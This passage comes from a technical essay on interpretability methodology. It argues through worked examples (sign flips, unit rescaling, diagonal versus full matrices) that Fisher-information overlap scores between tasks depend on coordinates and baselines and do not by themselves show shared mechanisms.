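| (1, 3) | −4 | (−2, 2, 6) | 4 | (2, −2, −6) |

For the second input, every entry of the gradient changes sign between the tasks, but the Fisher matrix contains only products of two entries, so the minus signs cancel. Averaged over the two inputs, the Fisher matrix for both tasks has rows (4, 4, −4), (4, 20, 12) and (−4, 12, 20). The tasks also have equal Fisher matrices under any other distribution of inputs, excluding inputs where w·x is zero, because the absolute value has no derivative there. The EWC overlap, the Task2Vec cosine and Fisher alignment are all 1. Changing coordinates doesn't make the matrices differ, because it multiplies both gradients by the same matrix and they remain equal up to sign.

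The two tasks are equally sensitive even to quite large changes to the weights, as long as the sign of w·x stays the same. Any such change moves both outputs by the same amount, though perhaps in opposite directions, and for this model the KL divergence is exactly half the squared change in the output. Yet the tasks are different functions, because swapping the temperatures reverses the answer on task A but doesn't change the answer on task B.

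The absolute value is only one case. Let s(x) be any rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each input without using the trained weights, and let f_B = s(x) f_A. Then ∇f_B = s(x)∇f_A, and since s² = 1, the Fisher matrices are identical. This also works for yes-or-no questions. If f is the log-odds of "yes" and p is its probability, the Fisher matrix is E[p(1 − p)∇f ∇fᵀ]. Reversing the sign of f swaps p and 1 − p, which leaves their product unchanged.

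Suppose task A is to judge whether a film review is positive, and task B is to give the same judgement but reverse it whenever the review has an even number of letters. If fixed code counts the letters and reverses the answer, task B includes a computation that task A lacks, but every overlap score is still 1.

This result occurs because squaring the gradients removes their sign, and a step without weights has no entries of its own in the Fisher matrix. Transformers have many such steps, including the nonlinear functions in MLP blocks and the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. These steps affect the Fisher matrix only through the gradients of the weights around them, and in these examples they change only the sign of those gradients.

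Even a step with weights can have zero Fisher sensitivity. If a neuron makes a hard yes-or-no decision, a tiny change to its weights leaves the decision unchanged on nearly every input, so the Fisher entries for those weights are zero. The network could therefore count letters using ordinary weights without the count showing up in the Fisher information.

### How much the shared step rescues

An obvious objection is that tasks A and B both use w·x. The network subtracts one temperature from the other in the same way for both tasks, and the absolute value is a small addition at the end. Someone who inferred shared mechanisms from the identical matrices would therefore be right about most of this network.

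The objection is correct for this network, but it relies on the formula, which shows w·x in both tasks. The matrices alone don't show how much of each task the common part covers. The score is 1 whether the extra step is an absolute value, a letter count, or something much longer than the common part, which is the gap in P4. The weights also differ in how well they fit P3, because w₁ and w₂ multiply the same raw temperatures on both tasks, while v multiplies a signed difference on task A and only its size on task B.

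It is also easy to construct a case with no common intermediate result. Let a single weight w multiply a feature u that is either +1 or −1, and let the output be wu. On task A, u records whether a number is even. On task B, it records whether a word is a noun. The Fisher entry is E[u²], which is 1 on both tasks. With several weights and features the matrix is E[u uᵀ], so the features on the two tasks need to agree only in their average products, and can represent anything at all. What the tasks have in common here is a multiplication. (A network that superposes several computations in one weight matrix has plenty of room for such cases.)

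So the objection restores a modest version of the inference (P2), that both tasks send signals through the same weights and their outputs react to those weights in the same way. Inferring a shared computation also requires evidence about what the signals represent.

### What the labels contribute

The true Fisher matrix depends on the inputs and the model's own predictions, but not on the dataset's labels, so two tasks with the same model and inputs have the same matrix. For example, if the inputs are numbers without a question attached, "is it even?" and "is it above 500?" have a Fisher overlap of exactly 1, even if the model can answer neither question.

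Labels can still matter indirectly. A prompt that states the question changes the input. In Task2Vec, the labels shape the retrained final layer, and through it the predictions. Achille and colleagues point out that their task description doesn't depend on the labels in any other way, and that permuting the labels leaves it unchanged. This makes sense, because telling cats from dogs is the same problem whichever of them is class 0.

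The empirical Fisher behaves differently. One example is a yes-or-no model with two weights and two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each input involves only one weight. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both inputs. Under labeling A, "yes" is correct for the first input and "no" is correct for the second. Labeling B is the reverse.

| | Diagonal for labeling A | Diagonal for labeling B | EWC overlap |
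|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | (0.045, 0.045) | (0.045, 0.045) | 1 |
| Empirical Fisher | (0.005, 0.405) | (0.405, 0.005) | 0.22 |

The large empirical entries belong to the examples that the model gets wrong. But the model performs the same computation in both cases, because its weights and inputs are the same, so the overlap of 0.22 is not evidence of separate mechanisms. The empirical Fisher also discards the signs of the gradients. If the model gave each answer a probability of 0.5, all the gradients would be +0.5 or −0.5, and two opposite labelings would have identical empirical matrices.

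For predicting transfer, however, the dependence on labels can be an advantage. In Sweeney's experiment with identical activations, the true Fisher matrix of the output layer at the answer position would have been the same for every task, so using it to choose training data would have been guesswork. The empirical Fisher matrix's success rate of 66.7 percent must have come from the labels. Comparing only the error signals did slightly better, at 72.2 percent, although the difference may not mean much with nine runs.

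### Keeping the sign

One way to keep the sign is to average the gradients before multiplying them. Let ḡ_A be the average gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers on task A, and ḡ_B the same for task B. To first order, a small training step on B helps A if the inner product ḡ_A·ḡ_B is positive and harms A if it is negative. Dividing this product by the lengths of the two vectors gives their cosine similarity. In Sweeney's terms, the cosine similarity compares the first moments of the gradients, while Fisher alignment compares their second moments. Computing it requires real labels, because the expected gradient is zero when labels are sampled from the model's own predictions.

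When the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the two opposite labelings have mean gradients that point in opposite directions (cosine −1) but a Fisher alignment of 1. This difference matters for predicting whether two tasks will interfere.

The mean gradients, however, are the same for the signed task and the absolute one. Suppose the correct scale is 2.5, so that v = 2 is too small. For the input (1, 3), the output is −4 instead of −5 on task A, and 4 instead of 5 on task B. The error and ∇f both change sign between the tasks, so their product is (2, −2, −6) on both. Averaged over the two inputs, the gradient is (2, 2, −2) on both tasks, so the cosine between the mean gradients is 1.

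If the outputs and correct answers of two tasks differ only by the same sign s, the tasks have the same loss on every input, because (sf − st)² = (f − t)², where f is the output and t is the correct answer. No quantity calculated from the gradients of the loss can then separate the tasks. Equal sensitivity correctly predicts transfer here, since a network that learns the correct scale on one task has learned it for the other. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network does the same thing on both.

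Mean gradients also miss sensitivities that the Fisher matrix captures, because opposite gradients cancel, as they do in the batched version of the empirical Fisher. This is a serious problem in a trained network, where the mean gradient on a well-learned task is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. If training on A and B together has reached a minimum of their total loss, then ḡ_A + ḡ_B = 0, so the cosine between them is −1 unless both are zero, however much the tasks share. Mean gradients are therefore more useful for choosing what to train on next than for describing a finished network.

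### Weights that every task needs

Tasks can overlap completely in Fisher sensitivity and still involve different computations. They can also overlap a good deal because some weights serve nearly everything the network does. A language model gets its first activations by looking up each word fragment in an embedding table. Normalization layers rescale the activations at every position in every text, and the early layers do much of the basic processing of the input. Overlap between circuits has a similar problem, because some MLP blocks appear in nearly all of them.

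Overlap in the embedding table, for example, may be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Unless the output layer uses the same table, the embedding of a token that never occurs in a task's texts has Fisher entries of zero, while the embedding of a token that occurs in every prompt can have large ones. Two tasks with the same prompt template will therefore overlap in these entries even if they require different computations.

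How much this matters depends on the model. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) summed the empirical Fisher of BERT models separately over the embeddings, the transformer layers and the output head. The transformer layers held most of the total in models of ordinary text, while the embeddings dominated in models of DNA sequences. An overlap score for two DNA tasks might therefore reflect mainly which sequence fragments the two datasets contain, while the same score in a text model would depend more on processing after the embeddings.

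Text models have this problem too. In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) used Task2Vec-style descriptions from GPT2-Large to map the relations between string tasks such as sorting and reversing. They report that the gradients of layers that process the input format "often drown out the subtle gradients of the reasoning layers". To counter this, they used only layers 10 to 32 of the model's 36 and scaled each layer's values to the same overall length so that no single layer could dominate. They also computed a description for a task with no rule to learn, in which the output is a random scramble of the input, and subtracted it from all the others.

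After these corrections, sorting, formatting and reversal tasks formed visible clusters. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which Ousherovitch and Wang call imperfect, and they don't report how much each correction contributed. They also assumed that the middle layers do the reasoning when they chose which layers to use. Still, needing so much correction to bring out the difference between sorting and reversal is a reason to be cautious about raw scores.

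*Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (Feng, Lin and Kao, 2026) studies LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them. For each task and each part of the model, the researchers ranked candidate directions in weight space by Fisher energy, which measures how strongly the outputs react to a small step in that direction. They compared the directions selected for different tasks in two Llama models. The easy and challenge halves of ARC, a science quiz, shared many directions, while most other pairs of tasks shared relatively few. Some directions still recurred across tasks. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which stays fixed while the data change.

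The paper's method selects the directions with the *lowest* Fisher energy, so the directions that recur across tasks are those to which the tasks are least sensitive, even though the paper describes them as "consistently identified as important". The architectural explanation for this repetition is also untested. The candidate directions come from the same pretrained weights for every task, so pretraining could explain it equally well. In either case, part of the overlap comes from the model and would appear for almost any pair of tasks.

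### Comparing with unrelated tasks

A simple calculation shows how much the baseline from unrelated tasks matters. Suppose that a fraction c of each task's total sensitivity lies in general-purpose weights, distributed in the same way on every task. The rest lies in other weights, which on their own would have an EWC overlap of q. The overall score is then

overlap = c + (1 − c)q

Two tasks with nothing specific in common have q = 0 but still have an overlap of c. An overlap of 0.7 corresponds to a q of only 0.25 if unrelated tasks overlap by 0.6, and to a q of 0.63 if they overlap by 0.2. Real sensitivities won't divide this neatly.

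Random numbers are a poor substitute for real unrelated tasks. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language tasks in T5-base, a mid-sized language model, using 32 examples of each. For every layer, it found the eight main directions of the incoming activations and the eight of the error signals, then scored how closely these directions coincide on two tasks, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Identical or related tasks mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and unrelated ones mostly below 0.6.

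A score of 0.5 is unremarkable compared with the scores for other tasks, although it would look like striking evidence of sharing compared with the score for random directions. Two random sets of eight directions among 768, the width of most layers in this model, have an expected score of 8/768, or about 0.01. Han and colleagues use the score to detect when a stream of training data has moved on to a new task, and they would treat 0.5 as a new task, since their threshold in the demonstration on T5-base was 0.65. Shuffling the entries of a Fisher matrix would also give a misleadingly low baseline, because it destroys the pattern common to all tasks along with the pattern specific to one.

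Han and colleagues also compared two separate samples from each task. This gives an upper reference point, since with 32 examples even a task compared with itself scores below 1. The order of the scores between the two reference points is informative, but it doesn't always reflect skills. Four of the tasks involve judging whether a text is positive or negative, yet the Yelp and Amazon reviews resembled each other more than they resembled the two sets of film reviews. They suggest that this is because Yelp and Amazon both use ratings. Half of the score also comes from activations alone, so similar texts would raise it even if the questions about them were unrelated.

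Ideal control tasks therefore share the prompt format, text length and possible answers of the tasks under study but require a different skill. The random scramble comes close because its inputs and outputs are also strings, but no model can learn to predict it, so it also differs in difficulty, which affects the Fisher matrix. Several control pairs are better than one because a single pair can't show how much scores vary among unrelated tasks. A score well above those of all the control pairs is good evidence that two tasks depend on some of the same specialized weights. It doesn't establish what those weights do, and the signed and absolute tasks would pass this test with their perfect score.

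## Dependence on how the weights are parameterized

Many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same network outputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this helps EWC, because with so many equally good solutions, there is probably one for the new task close to the old task's solution. But it is a problem for overlap scores, because two weight settings can produce the same outputs on every input and still have very different Fisher entries. The score can therefore change while the network's behaviour stays the same.

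### Rescaling a hidden unit

The simplest case involves a ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the unit receives an input x through a weight u and sends its result on through a weight v. It then contributes

v · max(0, ux)

to the output. Multiply u by a positive number α and divide v by α. Since max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), the unit's activation becomes α times as large, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels this exactly. (If the unit has several incoming weights and a bias, α multiplies all of them, and it divides every outgoing weight.)

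Call the new weights u′ = αu and v′ = v/α. The output depends on them only through u = u′/α and v = αv′, so by the chain rule

∂f/∂u′ = (1/α) ∂f/∂u and ∂f/∂v′ = α ∂f/∂v

Fisher entries are averages of squared gradients, so the entry for the incoming weight shrinks by a factor of α² and the entry for the outgoing weight grows by the same factor. For example, if rescaling increases a weight from 1 to 10, adding 0.1 changes it by 1 percent instead of 10 percent, so the outputs react a tenth as much.

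The network in which Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured overlap had 600 ReLU units, and therefore 600 such factors. Changing all of them would not alter its predictions.

Transformers allow even more changes to the weights that leave the function the same. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, so the scores depend only on the product of the query and key weight matrices. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that one can therefore multiply one of these matrices by any invertible matrix and undo this in the other. The same holds for the value and output matrices. Some designs restrict how queries and keys can be mixed, but Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that simple rescaling still preserves the function in current Llama-style models, in both the attention heads and the MLP blocks.

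### An example with three units

In a simple example, a network has three ReLU units, each with its own input, and its output f is the sum of their contributions. Each unit has one input weight and one output weight, and all six weights are 1. The network trains with squared loss, and the output noise is Gaussian with variance 1, so the Fisher matrix is F = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]. Half the inputs on task A are (√2, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, √2). On task B, half are (0, √2, 0) and half are (0, 0, √2). The first unit is therefore active only on task A, the second only on task B, and the third on both.

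When a unit is active, the gradient for each of its two weights is √2. The squared gradient is 2, and the unit is active half the time, so each of these weights has a Fisher entry of 1. Each task has four entries of 1 and two of 0. After normalization the nonzero entries are 0.25, and the tasks share two of them, so the EWC overlap is 0.50.

If we rescale the shared unit by α = 10, its entries become 0.01 and 100 on both tasks, and the EWC overlap becomes 100.01/102.01, or 0.98. If we rescale the two unshared units instead, the overlap is 2/102.01, or 0.02.

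| | EWC overlap | Fisher alignment | Task2Vec cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Shared unit rescaled by 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Unshared units rescaled by 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

All three networks give the same output for every input and use the same units for the same purposes, so any fact about how much mechanism the tasks share is the same in all three. Computing the full Fisher matrix doesn't help, because it gives exactly the same EWC overlaps in this example.

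Control tasks don't remove the problem either, because rescaling can change the order of the scores. Suppose task A uses two units and shares one with task B and the other with task C, while B and C each have another unit to themselves. If all the relevant Fisher entries are 1, A's overlap with each task is 0.50. Rescaling the unit A shares with B by 10 changes the overlap to 0.98 for A and B, and 0.10 for A and C. Rescaling the unit A shares with C instead swaps these two scores.

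Kim proved a similar result for gradients on a single task. If every attention head has its own scaling factor and a nonzero gradient, the factors can be chosen to rank the heads by gradient size in any order without changing the model's predictions. Kim also rescaled the heads in trained text classifiers and compared the three heads with the largest gradients in a layer before and after. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the original three was still in the top three.

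### The earlier debate about flat minima

Researchers met this difficulty earlier, when they tried to explain why neural networks generalize to data they haven't seen. One popular idea was that networks that generalize well lie in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase it. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

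*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) makes two arguments against this explanation. The first applies the rescaling above to whole layers. This changes the Hessian by the same factors as the Fisher matrix, so any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat. The second argument is that describing the weights in different coordinates, for instance by giving the length and direction of a weight vector separately, can also make a minimum look flatter or sharper. The paper concludes that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization of the model".

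Both arguments apply to Fisher overlap, but rescaling changes the overlap within a layer only if it scales the layer's units by different amounts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plotted the overlap separately by depth, and multiplying all the weights in a layer by one number changes all the layer's Fisher entries by the same factor, which cancels when each matrix is divided by its trace.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, corrected the flatness measure by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. They trained a small image classifier many times with different settings, and the better of their two layer-wide measures correlated at 0.91 with the gap between training and test error. When they rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, this correlation didn't change, while the correlation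 for the uncorrected measures became very weak. They also give a version for individual neurons, because the layer-wide one changes when neurons are rescaled individually.

The same fix works for the diagonal Fisher. It replaces Fᵢᵢ with wᵢ²Fᵢᵢ, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to a given percentage change in a weight. In the rescaled shared unit, this gives 10² × 0.01 = 1 for the incoming weight and 0.1² × 100 = 1 for the outgoing one, so the EWC overlap returns to 0.50. The fix doesn't correct for the more general mixing that attention heads allow.

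Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, gave a more general reply to Dinh and colleagues. The sharpness of the loss depends on how we measure the length of a step in weight space. A metric, which is a matrix G, defines the squared length of a step d as dᵀGd. People usually use Euclidean length without saying so, which means setting G to the identity matrix. When the coordinates change, G has to change with them. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian at a minimum, are then the same in all coordinates for any choice of G.

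For two tasks, one can do the same with the dot product behind Fisher alignment and replace tr(F_A F_B) with

tr(G⁻¹F_A G⁻¹F_B)

In the three-unit example, G starts as the identity. Reparameterizing the shared unit with u′ = 10u and v′ = v/10 changes both the G entries and the Fisher entries for these weights to 0.01 and 100. Dividing the Fisher entries by the G entries gives 1 and 1 again, so the alignment remains 0.50.

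This settles the matter only if we know that the coordinates have changed. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a reparameterization, which describes one network in two ways, from a symmetry, which turns one network into another with the same outputs. Suppose someone rescales the shared unit and saves the result as a new network. A researcher who loads it has no record of α, so she would naturally measure lengths with the identity matrix in the new weights and get an alignment of 1.00. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work, so they answer Dinh's second argument but not the first.

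One way to deal with symmetries is to use a metric that depends only on the network's outputs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix itself as G. In large networks, however, the Fisher matrix usually has no inverse, because moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the outputs. The common solution is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but the constant stays the same when the coordinates change. Ahmed and colleagues add one to a diagonal estimate of the Fisher matrix, and they acknowledge that the quantity they compute in their experiments is only approximately invariant.

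Other papers first remove the redundant directions. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach and uses a metric derived from the function the network computes. Overlap scores would also need such a metric, because after removing the redundant directions one would still have to decide how to compare step sizes across the remaining ones.

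### What stays the same in all coordinates

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. The Fisher matrix then becomes

F′ = J⁻ᵀ F J⁻¹

For the rescaled unit, J is diagonal, with α and 1/α in the entries for the rescaled weights. A small step d becomes d′ = Jd, so d′ᵀF′d′ = dᵀFd, and the formula for the KL divergence gives the same value. The argument's first premise, that outputs are sensitive to weights with large Fisher entries, therefore holds in any coordinates, but which weights have large entries depends on the coordinates.

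A change of coordinates transforms both tasks' Fisher matrices by the same Jacobian J. If F_A = cF_B in one set of coordinates, then F′_A = cF′_B in every other, so an EWC overlap of exactly 1 between full matrices stays 1 in any coordinates.

An overlap of zero can become positive when the weights are reparameterized. Suppose only task A uses weight w₁ and only task B uses weight w₂, each with a Fisher entry of 1, so their overlap is 0. The same weights can be written as w₁ = s and w₂ = s + t. Changing s now affects both tasks. The Fisher diagonals become (1, 0) for task A and (1, 1) for task B, and the EWC overlap is 0.71, whether computed from the diagonals or the full matrices. Rescaling alone couldn't do this, because a zero entry stays zero when multiplied, but the invertible matrices inside attention heads can mix weights in this way. Two versions of a network that behave identically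 may therefore differ in whether the tasks depend on separate weights.

What does survive is the ratio between the two tasks' sensitivities in certain directions. These ratios are the generalized eigenvalues of the pair (F_A, F_B), the numbers λ for which some direction d satisfies

F_A d = λ F_B d

Moving the weights in such a direction changes the outputs on task A λ times as much as those on task B, measured by KL divergence. Multiplying both sides of the equation by J⁻ᵀ and substituting d = J⁻¹d′ gives F′_A d′ = λF′_B d′, so λ is invariant.

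The three-unit example has six weights and therefore six directions. Changing the weights along one direction affects only task A, so λ is infinite, and along another it affects only task B, so λ is 0. In the shared unit's direction, λ is 1. The other three directions are the rescalings, which affect neither task, so the ratio is undefined. All of this holds for all three versions of the network.

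It may be more convenient to work with task A's share of the combined sensitivity, λ/(1 + λ), which is 1, 0 and 0.5 in these directions. The shares contain everything about the two matrices that doesn't depend on the coordinates. If we leave out the directions in which neither task has any sensitivity, we can always choose coordinates in which F_A + F_B is the identity matrix and F_A is diagonal, with the shares as its entries. Two pairs of tasks with the same shares then have the same Fisher matrices. So any score that uses only the Fisher matrices and is the same in all coordinates must be a function of the shares. The EWC overlap and Fisher alignment depend on the coordinates because they give more weight to directions with large sensitivities, and whether one direction's sensitivity is larger than another's depends on the units in which we measure the steps.

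Of the three scores, the Task2Vec cosine comes closest to this. It compares ratios, which are the shares one gets by treating each weight as a separate direction. Rescaling a weight multiplies the numerator and denominator of its ratio by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. In the three-unit example, the ratios for task A are 1 for each weight of the first unit, 0 for the second and 0.5 for the third, and the cosine is 0.20, whatever α is. Achille and colleagues wanted the ratio to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling.

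Rotating the coordinates does change it. If we describe the outgoing weights of the two unshared units by (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2, each new coordinate has an entry of 0.5 on both tasks, and the cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.50. (This is a weakness of diagonals in general.)

Even the invariance to rescaling doesn't fully carry over to Task2Vec, because Achille and colleagues average the Fisher entries within each filter before computing the ratio. For example, a filter might have two incoming weights, with entries of 1 and 3 on task A and 3 and 1 on task B. Both averages are 2, so the ratio is 0.5. Rescaling the unit that feeds the first weight can multiply that weight's entries by 100 on both tasks, which changes the averages to 51.5 and 150.5 and the ratio to about 0.25.

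Invariance also has a drawback, as the influence of barely used weights on the Task2Vec cosine shows. Kim found a related problem with pruning, which removes parts of a network that seem unimportant. When he adjusted each pair of weight matrices to have equal norms before computing the gradients, pruning always removed the same heads from equivalent models, but removing them could still hurt accuracy.

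### The coordinates that training chooses

In practice, people measure overlap by computing both Fisher matrices in the same weights of a trained network, without rescaling its units first. It seems reasonable to say that training determines the coordinates, and that rescaled versions of the network are irrelevant because nobody uses them.

There is something to this, since training doesn't choose the scale of a unit arbitrarily. The loss L stays constant when u grows and v shrinks by the same factor, so

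u ∂L/∂u = v ∂L/∂v

Gradient descent with very small steps changes u² at a rate proportional to the left-hand side and v² at a rate proportional to the right-hand side. u² − v² therefore stays constant during training, so a unit that starts with two small weights ends with two of nearly equal size. Weight decay, which penalizes u² + v², strengthens the effect because, for a given product uv, the sum is smallest when the weights are equal in size. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) lists equal norms for incoming and outgoing weights as the condition that corresponds to the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU neuron.

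Published models seem to be fairly well balanced too. Kim examined paired attention matrices in eight of them and could balance each pair with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Rescaling the shared unit in the three-unit example by 0.837 raises the EWC overlap only from 0.50 to 0.52. The factor of 10 proves that the score can change, but it greatly exaggerates the likely error in an ordinary trained network.

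The defence works best for predictions about further training. Gradient descent depends on the coordinates, so a score that predicts its effects must depend on them too. By the earlier calculation, a training step of size η on task B moves the outputs on task A by about ½η² tr(F_A F_B), if task B's labels follow the model's predictions. With the original weights, the trace is 4 and the movement is 2η². Rescaling the shared unit by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but raises the trace to about 10,000, so the same step moves the outputs on task A about 2,500 times as much, and the network would forget task A much faster. Kim found a smaller effect in his text classifiers, where rescaling made the first-order change in a pair's product 10 to 23 times as large for the same learning rate.

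When we rescale the unshared units instead, the EWC overlap drops to 0.02, but the trace is still 4, and a step on task B disturbs task A exactly as much as before. The overlap drops because the step now moves task B's own outputs much further, and a normalized score measures interference relative to that kind of effect. The unnormalized trace is therefore the better measure for predicting forgetting at a fixed learning rate.

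The coordinates also have to be the ones used in training. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them that is the product of two small matrices, A and B. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) derives the Fisher matrix for A and B from that of the full weights and argues that this is the one to use. Adam, a very common training method, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, this amounts to using a different metric from plain gradient descent, and when they took the metric into account, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent. An overlap computed in the raw weights assumes the metric of plain gradient descent. Kim points out that several compression methods begin by rescaling or rotating the weights without changing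 the outputs, so some published models may no longer have the weights that training produced.

The defence is much weaker for claims about what the network computes. Training keeps u² − v² constant, so the final weights depend on the initial ones. Suppose the shared unit in the three-unit example had started with u² − v² = 3 and training had still reached a product of 1. Its Fisher entries would then add up to √(3² + 4), or 3.6, instead of 2, and the EWC overlap would be 0.64. This network would give the same output as the original on every input. Treating the overlap as the amount of shared mechanism would therefore imply that the tasks share more in one network than in the other, even though the networks' training differed only in the size of two random initial weights.

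Kim's pruning tests give a more practical reason for doubt, because they show that trained coordinates can be badly misleading about what a network relies on. In one test, he removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a model that judges film reviews, and did the same with a rescaled version of the model. The two sets of 22 differed by only four heads, but the rescaled version kept an accuracy of 94.84 percent, while the one in its original weights fell to 50.92 percent, close to guessing. This is a single case, picked because it had the largest gap, and gradient size on one task is a different measure from overlap between two.

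Overlap and shared mechanisms may still go together in ordinary trained networks, but researchers would have to establish this by measuring mechanisms in some other way. Similarly, Dinh and colleagues didn't dispute that networks in flatter minima had tended to generalize better in experiments, but they argued that flatness couldn't explain this without further assumptions. Meanwhile, researchers can adapt Kim's procedure to find out how much a particular result depends on the coordinates. They would rescale the units by random factors, check that the outputs stay the same, and recompute the overlap for every pair of tasks, including the controls. If modest factors change which pairs overlap most, the ranking reflects the scale of the weights more than the tasks.

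## Diagonal approximations and interactions between weights

Rescaling distorts the entries of a Fisher matrix, and keeping only the diagonal also discards information about how the weights interact. Two tasks can be equally sensitive to each individual weight and still depend on entirely different combinations of weights.

With g_A and g_B as the gradients on independent examples from the two tasks, the dot product of the full Fisher matrices is again

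E[(g_A·g_B)²]

while the dot product of their diagonals is

Σᵢ E[g_A,i²] E[g_B,i²]

Expanding the square in the first expression gives the second, plus a term E[g_A,i g_A,j] E[g_B,i g_B,j] for every pair of different weights i and j. This term is negative if the gradients of the two weights tend to have the same sign on one task and opposite signs on the other. Each term may be tiny, but a network with n weights has n² − n of them. With a million equally sensitive weights, a correlation of only 0.001 between the gradients of each pair makes the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries about as large as the sum of the squared diagonal entries.

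### A sum and a difference

The smallest example is a network with two weights and output f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On task A the input is always (1, 1), and on task B it is always (1, −1). With weights of 7 and 3, the network outputs 10 on task A and 4 on task B. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights equals the input, so with squared loss the Fisher matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) on task A, and rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on task B.

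Both diagonals are (1, 1), so all three diagonal scores equal 1. But the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, so the Fisher alignment and EWC overlap of the full matrices are both 0.

The full matrices correctly predict what training does here. To raise the answer on task A from 10 to 12, gradient descent moves the weights to 8 and 4, and the answer on task B is still 4. The diagonals would have wrongly predicted interference, even though Fisher overlap is supposed to be good at this kind of forecast because the forecast needs only P1 and P2.

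Both tasks still depend on both weights, because changing either weight alone changes both answers. But task A depends on the sum of the weights and task B on their difference. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees to use (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, the diagonals become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every diagonal score drops from 1 to 0, while the full scores stay at 0.

This is superposition in miniature. A larger version is a weight matrix that is the sum of two rank-one parts:

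W = u_A v_Aᵀ + u_B v_Bᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern v and writes one output pattern u. If v_A and v_B are perpendicular, neither part affects the other's result. If every entry of both patterns is also +1 or −1, every weight in the matrix is as sensitive on task A as on task B. With 1,024 inputs, 1,024 such patterns can all be perpendicular to one another, so one matrix can hold 1,024 separate computations, any two of which have a diagonal overlap of 1 and a full overlap of 0. Random sign patterns nearly achieve this, since the full alignment between two of them averages 1/1,024.

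### Addition and multiplication

In a second example, the tasks do have something in common. A layer computes h = Wx, where W is the two-by-two identity matrix and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independently +1 or −1. Task A outputs h₁ + h₂ and task B outputs h₁h₂. The gradients of the outputs are:

| Weight | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | x₁ | x₁x₂ |
| W₁₂ | x₂ | 1 |
| W₂₁ | x₁ | 1 |
| W₂₂ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |

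Every gradient is +1 or −1, so every diagonal entry is 1 on both tasks and the diagonal overlap is 1. The off-diagonal entries differ because the gradient of W₁₁ always equals that of W₂₁ on task A and that of W₂₂ on task B. Each full matrix has eight entries of 1 and eight of 0, and only the four 1s on the diagonal are in the same positions in both, so the alignment is 4/8, or 0.5.

It is tempting to read 0.5 as "half the mechanism is shared". But both tasks use the whole of W in the same way, to copy the inputs into h, and they differ only in what happens afterwards. Chance would also produce 0.5 here. Each task is equally sensitive to two directions out of four, and two planes chosen at random in four dimensions have an average alignment of exactly 0.5. The full matrix corrects the diagonal's error about which combinations of weights matter, but it still needs a baseline, and it still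 doesn't measure mechanisms. (The signed and absolute temperature tasks had identical full matrices.)

### What a low diagonal score rules out

High diagonal overlap therefore guarantees nothing about full overlap, but zero diagonal overlap guarantees that full overlap is also zero. If Σᵢ E[g_A,i²] E[g_B,i²] = 0, then every term is zero, because none can be negative. So for each weight, the mean squared gradient is zero on at least one task, and the gradient itself is zero on all of that task's examples. Every product g_A,i g_B,i is then zero, so g_A·g_B and the full overlap are zero too.

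For the EWC overlap, a stronger statement holds: the score from the full matrices can never exceed the score from the diagonals. The full score is the sum of the singular values of √F̂_A √F̂_B, which equals tr(U √F̂_A √F̂_B) for some orthogonal matrix U. This trace splits into one term per weight,

eᵢᵀ √F̂_B U √F̂_A eᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the term is at most the length of √F̂_A eᵢ times the length of √F̂_B eᵢ, which is √(âᵢ b̂ᵢ). Adding up these limits gives the diagonal score. A diagonal EWC overlap of 0.1 therefore does show that the tasks depend on nearly separate directions in the current weights, although they could still run two copies of one algorithm. In practice, scores that low may be rare, given that independent random sensitivities can already produce 0.64.

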